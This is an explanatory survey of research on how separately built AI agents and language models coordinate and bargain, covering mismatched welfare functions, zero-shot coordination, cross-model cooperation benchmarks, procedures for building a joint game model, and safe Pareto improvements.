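### What separately trained agents did

In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* (working draft, March 2021), Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues studied the problem with a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky. In each round, two players separately choose a concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose different concerts.

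A welfare function scores an outcome for the players as a group. Adding the payoffs favours Bach, with 5 against 4, while maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky, with 2 against 1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both alternate between the two, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, the later paper from this project, defines normative disagreement as the situation where developers have trained their agents on inconsistent welfare functions. It leaves out rules that nobody could defend as impartial, such as one that favours payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. It also leaves out symmetric games, where all impartial functions select tossing a coin that both players can see.

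The researchers used two learning algorithms. One was a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, in which an agent learns to play its part in the outcome with the highest welfare and punishes a partner that appears to cheat. Some agents maximised the total payoff, while others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. The other algorithm, LOLA, has no explicit welfare function. Each learner adjusts its behaviour while taking into account how this will affect what its partner learns next. These are the average payoffs from 40 training runs:

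| Algorithm and pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, separate runs, both total payoff | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Tit-for-tat, separate runs, both inequality-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, separate runs, different welfare functions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, separate runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |

Agents with the same welfare function did well even if they had never played each other, but agents with different welfare functions never chose the same concert. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated.

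The LOLA results are more worrying for developers who expect a shared method to be enough for agents to coordinate. All the agents learned the same game by the same procedure, but some runs settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating. When agents from different runs met, they did slightly worse than two players choosing by coin toss, who would average 1.5 and 0.75. Even with an explicit rule to aim for the highest total payoff, some runs learned to split equally instead, and the researchers discarded those runs.

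### Agents that can change their rule

A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. The 2021 paper's version gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one and, if its partner seems to be following another, picks again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain as following a different rule.

The researchers tested this in a harder game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins. They can collect some coins only together, which gives the highest total payoff but favours one player. Each can also collect certain coins alone, so a rule that cares about equality lets the disadvantaged player do this from time to time. An agent that maximises the total may see this as cheating. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* gives these scores for separately trained agents,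 where 1 is the best result under either welfare function and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate:

| Row player accepts | Column player accepts total payoff only | Column player accepts inequality-averse only | Column player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making one player flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91. The opposite pairing of single rules already scored 0.92, probably because the rules clash only if the disadvantaged player takes extra coins and its partner objects, and a disadvantaged player that maximises the total never takes them.

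Flexibility has a cost, though. In a simpler version for Bach or Stravinsky, each agent announces which rules it accepts, and a random draw picks one that both accept. If there is none, the agents follow their own rules and get nothing. Player 1 prefers the total-payoff rule and player 2 the inequality-averse one:

| | Player 2 accepts only its favourite | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only its favourite | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
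| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both are flexible, either can gain by insisting on its favourite. For either player, insisting is better on average if the chance that the other is flexible is above two in three. Two agents that each think the other is 70 per cent likely to be flexible will both insist and get nothing. The agents now have a bargaining problem over which rule to announce, as Torges's regress predicts. If the players don't care which option they match on, they lose nothing by accepting every option.

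No algorithm can remove this trade-off entirely. If player 1 plays its part in the Bach equilibrium while player 2 plays its part in the Stravinsky one, player 1 can't average more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from the Stravinsky equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 can't average more than 1. An agent that does better than this against stubborn partners can't be playing an equilibrium strategy, so some other partner could exploit it.

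These experiments assume that the agents share the same correct model of the game, including each other's payoffs, so they isolate the effect of using different rules. Real negotiators may also disagree about the fallback or how much each would gain. A flexible agent could then mistake a different model for a different rule, or for cheating.

### Meeting a partner for the first time

Zero-shot coordination means that an agent plays well with a partner it has never practised with or watched play. Researchers mostly study it in games where the partners always receive the same payoff, so none has a reason to insist on an outcome that favours itself.

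Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of two strangers who must each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers earn 1 point if both players pull the same one, and the tenth earns 0.9. Agents that train by playing with themselves, a method called self-play, settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point in training. Since nothing distinguishes the nine, agents from different runs match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, which self-play would never choose.

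Other-Play trains an agent with a partner that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game. A rule such as "pull the fourth lever" stops working, because the partner's fourth lever is a different one, but both agents can still recognise the lever that pays 0.9. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, Other-Play agents scored higher with separately trained partners than self-play agents did. Early results with human partners were also better.

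The method applies the idea behind Harsanyi and Selten's rule that isomorphic games must have matching solutions, but this doesn't always leave one answer. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two levers and two rounds. Players gain 1 point in each round if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round.

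In the first round, the two players can only choose at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan earns 0.5 points on average, so Other-Play can learn either. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and their average falls to −0.5. In the experiments, Other-Play agents from different runs learned incompatible plans.

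Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by adding a tie-breaker. Each developer trains up to 32 agents and keeps the one that scores highest on a function that all the developers share. In the experiment, the function was a neural network with random weights that every developer generated from the same seed. The agents came close to the best possible score. But the developers must agree on the function beforehand, and zero-shot coordination is supposed to work without such agreements. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to share general ideas, such as "repeat what worked", but not code or random seeds. They admit the line between the two is vague.

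Nobody minds whether the rule is to repeat or to switch, but in a negotiation A and B would each want a tie-breaker that favoured their own side. Other-Play removes arbitrary habits from an agent's choices, which would help two negotiators who read the same options in different orders, but it doesn't determine whether they should maximise the sum of the payoffs or equalise them.

### Do language models from different companies match?

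Recent work has moved from small trained agents to language models not trained specifically for these games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compares 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. The models' coordination scores were close, from 0.62 to 0.85, but their rates of cooperation in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than the model's size did.

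Cooperation rates also changed between generations of models, falling from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's Flash models. Two agents that work well together could therefore stop doing so after one company upgrades its model.

The same paper's bargaining results are more encouraging. In the negotiation games between different models, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total and did not depend on how cooperative a model was elsewhere. Two models that each demanded 51 per cent would narrowly fail to agree, and two that each demanded 32 per cent would leave 36 per cent unclaimed. Individual rounds could still have had incompatible demands that the averages don't show. Also, only 16 of the 25 models, most of them small, played against different models, and the strongest models played only against fixed strategies.

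Dividing 100 tokens when both fallbacks are zero is also an easy test, because the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all recommend 50–50, and models could match without sharing a rule. Only a game in which these solutions disagree, such as the one with the cap on B's share, could show whether the models use the same rule.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about risks from AI, each built around a simple game. In 141 of them, the two sides wanted to choose the same option but preferred different ones. Each side read the story from its own point of view and couldn't communicate. Two copies of the same model matched in only 47 per cent of these cases on average, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with 68 per cent. GPT-5 Nano matched itself in 23 per cent, about the rate expected if a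 model chose its own side's favourite 87 per cent of the time, whichever side it was on.

The models did much better when the two sides had no conflict, matching 85 per cent of the time when the prompt stated the payoffs. Shuffling the order of the options cut this by 10.5 percentage points, so part of the agreement came from picking whichever option was listed first. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped by only 3 to 6 points.

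Across all the games, pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average than pairs of copies. Most of this loss fell on the most cooperative models, so the gap is not a direct measure of the effect of independent design. A model that cooperates with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma will score lower against one that defects, even if both understand the game and neither has made a mistake in selecting an equilibrium.

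### Is similar training enough?

Most large language models are trained on overlapping text with similar methods. If this makes them negotiate similarly, mismatched rules may be rare in practice.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this view. The researchers paired 23 open-weight models in every combination, including each with itself, and measured how similarly the two models in a pair represent the same texts internally. One game was a five-round demand game over a dollar, in which the players saw each other's demands and reasoning after each round. More similar pairs earned more, and going from no similarity to complete similarity on the researchers' scale raised each player's winnings by an estimated 14 to 30 per cent, depending on which texts they used to measure similarity.

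Across the four games that tested cooperation, this internal similarity was a better predictor of the results than whether the two models were identical, came from the same family or were close in size. Models from the same developer were not always similar, and the least similar pair was the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3.

Potter and colleagues also checked whether similar models won more simply because they made similar demands, and found that the link between similarity and winnings remained after they controlled for the gap between the two demands. But this gap is a poor measure of whether demands are compatible. Demands of 60 and 40 cents are compatible despite a gap of 20, while two demands of 60 have no gap and fail. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that similar models won more because they more often made compatible demands. It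 also can't show that similarity caused the higher winnings, because similarity wasn't randomly assigned.

Similarity is most useful when both sides face the same choice. Two models trained on the same text can both work out that an equal split is the obvious answer. When the sides have different interests, a shared habit such as "ask for slightly more than half" makes their demands incompatible. In the tests by Cobben and colleagues, copies of the same model failed to match each other despite identical training. The LOLA agents also shared a training method and differed only by chance.

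Torges compares AI developers with human cultures. In the ultimatum game, Western students' average offers to the other player are usually 42 to 48 per cent, whereas average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies find that people cooperate less with members of other cultures than with their own. Torges treats this lower cooperation as weak evidence for mismatched rules, because distrust of strangers could also cause it.

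Developers could find out whether their agents' rules are compatible by testing the agents against each other before release. Torges suggests shared training environments or tournaments, which might reveal incompatible behavior while it is still easy to change. Another option is to require each new system to pass a test against those already in use. Later developers would then adapt to earlier ones, so the first developer to release a system could choose the rule that suited it best. Torges warns that this might encourage developers to race to be first.

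## Can agents settle on a common model, or do without one?

Two agents with different models could build a shared model before they bargain. They could also keep their own models and change the negotiation so that both do at least as well as they would have without the change, whatever their models lead them to demand.

### Reporting models and averaging them

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes a procedure for building a joint model. Each agent has a private model of the game and reports a model to the other, truthfully or not. If the two reports are too far apart, the agents abandon the procedure and act on their private models. Otherwise they combine the reports, for example by averaging the payoffs, and apply one rule to the combined model.

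Clifton's example is a noisy version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and both do badly if both dare. These payoffs, A's first, illustrate it:

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each agent knows every payoff except the 5 that A gets by daring alone, which it estimates with a random error. By default, each agent plays its part in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in its own model. The two equilibria without randomisation both have a true total payoff of 6, so an agent's error determines which of them it prefers. It prefers the one where A dares if its estimate is above 5, and the one where B dares if its estimate is below 5.

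Both dare when A's estimate is too high and B's is too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Both swerve another quarter of the time. Each agent's average payoff is (−9 + 5 + 1 + 3)/4 = 0. If they always agreed on which equilibrium to play, each would average 3.

Suppose A's estimate is 5.3 and B's is 4.5. If each acts on its own model, both dare. If they report their estimates honestly, the average is 4.9, so the total payoff is 5.9 if only A dares and 6 if only B dares. A therefore swerves and gets 1, and B dares and gets 5.

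A could do better by lying. If it reports 5.8, the average is 5.15, so A dares and gets 5. The agents can discourage this by agreeing to abandon the procedure when their reports differ by more than 1. Honest reports are close enough to meet this condition, but if A reports 5.8, the agents abandon the procedure and both dare. A then gets −9 instead of the 1 it would get by reporting honestly.

Honest agents sometimes lose out under the same cutoff. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, honest reports differ by more than 1 about 16 per cent of the time. The agents then both dare in about 7 per cent of all games, and each averages about 2.1. Clifton accepts this loss, concluding that agents who can't verify each other's models must sometimes refuse to combine them.

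In the simulation, Clifton used a σ of 0.5 and a much looser cutoff of eight times σ, chosen by trial and error. The developers chose how far their agents would exaggerate, up to one σ, and over 1,000 simulated games those choices had a single equilibrium. In the illustrative game, if σ is the standard deviation, the looser cutoff almost never rejects a report. An agent that exaggerates by the maximum against an honest one therefore gets its favourite outcome 76 per cent of the time instead of 50. Both developers do best to choose the maximum, so the two exaggerations cancel out and each agent averages 3.

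The agents still need to agree on how to combine their reports and which rule to apply. Clifton acknowledges that developers therefore face the same selection problems when they train their agents. An overview of this work by the Center on Long-Term Risk argues more modestly that the procedure gives developers a fairly clear target to coordinate on.

Agents that share a model can still reach a bad outcome, because the model can be wrong or can imply that they should fight. Clifton gives the example of two states that both underestimate the risk of a false alarm and put their nuclear weapons on sensitive triggers.

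### Negotiating over categories

A and B can average their models only if both have the same rows and columns. They can average two estimates of the same payoff, but not a model that contains a joint project with one that doesn't. If they sort cases into different categories, they have to agree on the categories before averaging.

LiCalzi and Maagli (2015), in *Bargaining over a common categorisation*, study a game in which two players, Primus and Secunda, must settle on how to divide a disc into two categories. Each point on the disc might be a kind of damage that an insurance contract has to treat as either an accident or wear. Each player has already divided the disc with a straight line, and they now need a common one. Primus chooses where it meets the top of the circle and Secunda chooses where it meets the bottom, both limited to points between their original lines. Each wants to minimise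 the area that the common line classifies differently from their own.

If the original lines don't cross, the players disagree about a single region, and whatever one gains the other loses. Each does best by keeping their own endpoint, regardless of what the other does. The player with the wider range of points to choose from tends to do better.

If the lines cross, both players can end up worse off than with a line halfway between theirs. Suppose the lines cross at right angles in the centre, so that the players disagree about two opposite quarters of the disc. A halfway line would misclassify 25 per cent of the disc for each player. In the only equilibrium, each player moves their endpoint a quarter of the way towards the other's. The common line then misses the centre, and each player thinks it misclassifies 29.7 per cent.

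The extra 4.7 per cent is a triangle that both players had originally put in the same category, and the common line moves it to the other one. LiCalzi and Maagli call this a "retraction of consensus". So two negotiators who start with different categories can end up with a shared model that both think is wrong about something they used to agree on. In the model, the players care only about preserving their own categories, but parties to a contract would also care about the money that depends on those categories.

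### Improving a game without predicting its outcome

In 2022, the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements. In their setup, people who send delegates to play a game for them jointly change the game so that, whatever the delegates would have done originally, the corresponding result of the new game is at least as good for everyone. The people don't need to agree on what would have happened in the original game.

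For example, suppose companies A and B send delegates to divide 100 units. Each delegate demands 60 or 40, and may also bring a lawsuit that is ready to file. If both bring lawsuits and both demand 60, the trial leaves each company with a loss of 20. If both bring lawsuits but only one demands 60, each company gets what its delegate demanded, and if both demand 40, each gets 50. If only one brings a lawsuit, its company gets 90 and the other loses 30. If neither brings a lawsuit, the payoffs are the same as when both do, except that two demands of 60 end in a stalemate and both companies get nothing.

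Coming without a lawsuit is a strictly dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy is better whatever the other side does. Both delegates will therefore bring lawsuits. Now suppose the companies agree that neither will bring one, and each tells its delegate to treat a stalemate as a loss of 20:

| Demands | Payoffs with lawsuits | Payoffs the delegates pursue without lawsuits | What the companies get without lawsuits |
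|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | −20, −20 | −20, −20 | 0, 0 |
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 40 and 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 | 40, 60 |
| 40 and 40 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands clash, each company is 20 units better off than it would have been, and otherwise nothing changes. Neither company has to predict whether the demands will clash.

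The unusual instructions matter because delegates who knew that a stalemate cost nothing would have less reason to avoid one. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each would demand 60 a fifth of the time instead of a seventh, and each company's average payoff would fall from 48.6 to 48. With the instructions, it rises from 48.6 to 49.

### What the two assumptions require

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, state the two assumptions behind such arguments:

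- Removing strictly dominated strategies from a game does not change how the players play it.
- If two games are isomorphic and have no strictly dominated strategies, the players play them in corresponding ways.

Neither assumption is a prediction of how anyone will play a particular game. The delegates don't have to play an equilibrium, and the example still holds if they always clash.

The second assumption is weaker than Harsanyi and Selten's rule for isomorphic games, because it doesn't let the players swap places. A's delegate may always get 60 against B's, as long as this carries over to the new game. The assumption therefore doesn't force the players to randomise when their positions are symmetric.

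The assumption can still fail if agents respond to wording, as language models often do. Suppose both delegates would have demanded 40 with lawsuits, but "talks without lawyers" sounds friendlier and makes A's delegate demand 60. B then gets 40 instead of 50, so the change was not safe for B. A delegate can meet the assumption without ignoring labels altogether. For example, it can always demand the first number on its list, provided the companies keep the list in the same order.

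Disagreement about the fallback can also block the change. If A expects to win the trial and gain 30, it prefers a trial to a stalemate and will refuse. A smaller disagreement may do no harm. If A expects to lose 20 at trial and B expects A to lose 50, both still think A is better off with a stalemate. The formal results assume a single payoff table, so they don't cover this case, but the same reasoning applies if each delegate keeps the figures it already had.

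A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes another kind of change, in which the parties bargain as before but, if they fail to agree, simulate the conflict and honour the result. This might suit A, who would keep its chance of winning. But A and B would have to trust the same simulation, and they might disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about the trial.

The 2025 paper also considers someone who chooses which game others will play, such as a friend of both players. In one example, the friend compares two versions of Chicken. Removing a dominated strategy from the first gives a game that is isomorphic to the second, with each payoff x becoming 2x + 4. This raises every payoff in the example, so the friend should choose the second version. With arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is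 co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. With natural assumptions like the two above, chaining simple comparisons is enough, and Oesterheld and Conitzer give an efficient algorithm.

### Promises that others can check

In the lawsuit example, each company has to trust that the other gave its delegate the unusual instructions. This is hard to check, especially if the delegate is a person. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check by watching what the players do.

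One kind is a promise not to use certain actions. Another is a promise to play a token game, in which the players agree beforehand what they will do for each pair of moves, then write down moves that have no meaning by themselves. In the paper's example, two countries dispute a seaway. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Claiming all of it is strictly dominated, so by default each country claims only the disputed part.

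Each country may expect to get 5 by sending its navy while the other makes an announcement. No single agreement can give both of them 5, because the highest possible total is 7. They can still both gain by writing "navy" or "announcement" on paper, revealing the papers together, and then acting as follows:

| What the papers say | Payoffs in the original dispute | Payoffs in the token game | What the countries then do |
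|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Mix 20% of (2, 2), 40% of (8, −1) and 40% of (−1, 8) |
| "Navy" and "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Mix two thirds of (8, −1) and one third of (−1, 8) |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Mix equal parts of (2, 2) and (−10, −10) |

The outcomes worth 8 and −1 arise when both countries claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy. Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game, so the two games are isomorphic. (The paper's table has −5.5 in the last row, which doesn't fit its formula.) The countries can use public random numbers to choose from each mixture, so each can see whether the other keeps its promise. An agent that responds to the size of payoffs could still play the two games differently.

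### How often such improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, added promises to destroy some of one's own payoff and promises to make payments. They then searched 350,000 random two-player games, with three to nine actions per player, for improvements of each kind:

| What the players can commit to | Games with an improvement | Games where only one player can gain | Games where both can gain but prefer different improvements |
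|---|---|---|---|
| A single outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| New instructions for delegates | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| A token game and destroying payoffs | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| A token game and payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make improvements much more common, but in most of these games only one player can gain. The other loses nothing but has no reason to help bring the improvement about. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the percentages don't show how often real negotiations could be improved.

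None of the token games in the table helps in the division of 100 units with linear payoffs. In an isomorphic game, each player's new payoffs are a straight-line function of the old ones. Every exact division already gives the players the maximum total of 100, so changing its payoffs would leave one player worse off. The payoffs from 70–30 and 60–40 must therefore stay the same. A straight-line function that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, so the payoffs from failed talks can't improve either.

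Sauerberg and Oesterheld have another method that does work here. A and B promise always to divide the full 100 units, but to keep only what their demands would have given them. The rest, which would have been wasted, goes to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance. If A demands 70 and B demands 50, A gets 40, B gets nothing, and the outsider gets 60. An outsider who expects the demands to waste 6 units on average could pay A and B up to 3 each for this right, which they would gain whatever happens.

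The sale must not affect the demands. A and B can't make other promises beforehand, because they could raise the price by committing to waste more. The outsider can't influence the talks, and the price has to stay secret until the talks end, since a high price would suggest that the outsider expects them to fail.

### Choosing an improvement and agreeing to use it

The players may prefer different improvements. In the random games where payments allowed both players to gain, they did so 63 per cent of the time. Where new instructions for delegates allowed both to gain, they did so only 3 per cent of the time, though such improvements were rarer. Bargaining over improvements can therefore bring back the original difficulty, although the players can always return to the original game.

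A player may also worry that accepting an improvement will encourage the other to demand more. The Center's agenda compares this to moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks. In the lawsuit example, A might tell its delegate to demand 60 because a clash has become less harmful. B then has a reason to take part only if it believes A would demand the same amount whether or not B takes part.

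*Safe Pareto Improvements* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses both problems with programs that can read each other. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and both programs are willing to renegotiate, each proposes a set of better outcomes, and they choose one that is in both sets. According to the agenda, the paper gives conditions under which every agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything.

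This guarantee helps when fighting is worse than surrendering. It doesn't help B, which gets nothing whether it fails to agree on a division of the 100 units or concedes everything. The result also assumes that agents don't expect others to punish them for offering to renegotiate. According to the agenda, one of the algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

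Oesterheld points out another gap in the argument for safe improvements. An improvement may be better than the original game no matter how the delegates would have played it, but a company also has options besides those two. Instead of letting its delegate choose the demand, A could publicly order it to demand 60 and hope that B gives way.

### Who writes the shared model

Developers could avoid some of these problems by settling on a common model before negotiation starts. The Center's overview suggests that they agree on standards for how their agents bargain. Torges discusses building either separate but compatible systems or one joint system. A negotiation platform could also act as a mediator and specify the fallback, the list of agreements, the units and the selection rule for all its users.

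As in the earlier examples, counting A's 40 units in the disagreement point gives 70–30, ignoring them gives 50–50, and incompatible claims leave A with 40 and B with nothing. The table shows what firms would get on average if they sometimes negotiate from A's position and sometimes from B's:

| How often the firm is in A's position | Protocol counts the 40 | Protocol ignores the 40 | No protocol, incompatible claims |
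|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62 | 50 | 32 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 20% | 38 | 50 | 8 |

All three firms do better under either protocol than when their claims are incompatible. The firm that is on each side equally often doesn't care which protocol it gets, but the other two prefer different ones. If one of those two writes the protocol, it can gain 12 units per negotiation without breaking any rule.

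A mediator that asks about fallbacks has the same trouble with false reports as Clifton's agents. Under the Nash solution, A could raise its share from 70 to 80 by claiming a fallback of 60 instead of 40. Ignoring fallbacks removes the reason to lie, but a firm that really can get 60 elsewhere will leave a platform that offers it 50. Under the outside-option principle, A would gain nothing by claiming 50 instead of 40, but claiming 60 would still raise its share from 50 to 60, so the mediator would need evidence for large claims.

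Giving both agents the same payoff table may also change their behaviour. According to *The Multi-Agent Minefield*, a summary of the GT-HarmBench tests, language models that were shown numerical payoffs were more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium but less likely to reach the outcome with the highest total payoff.
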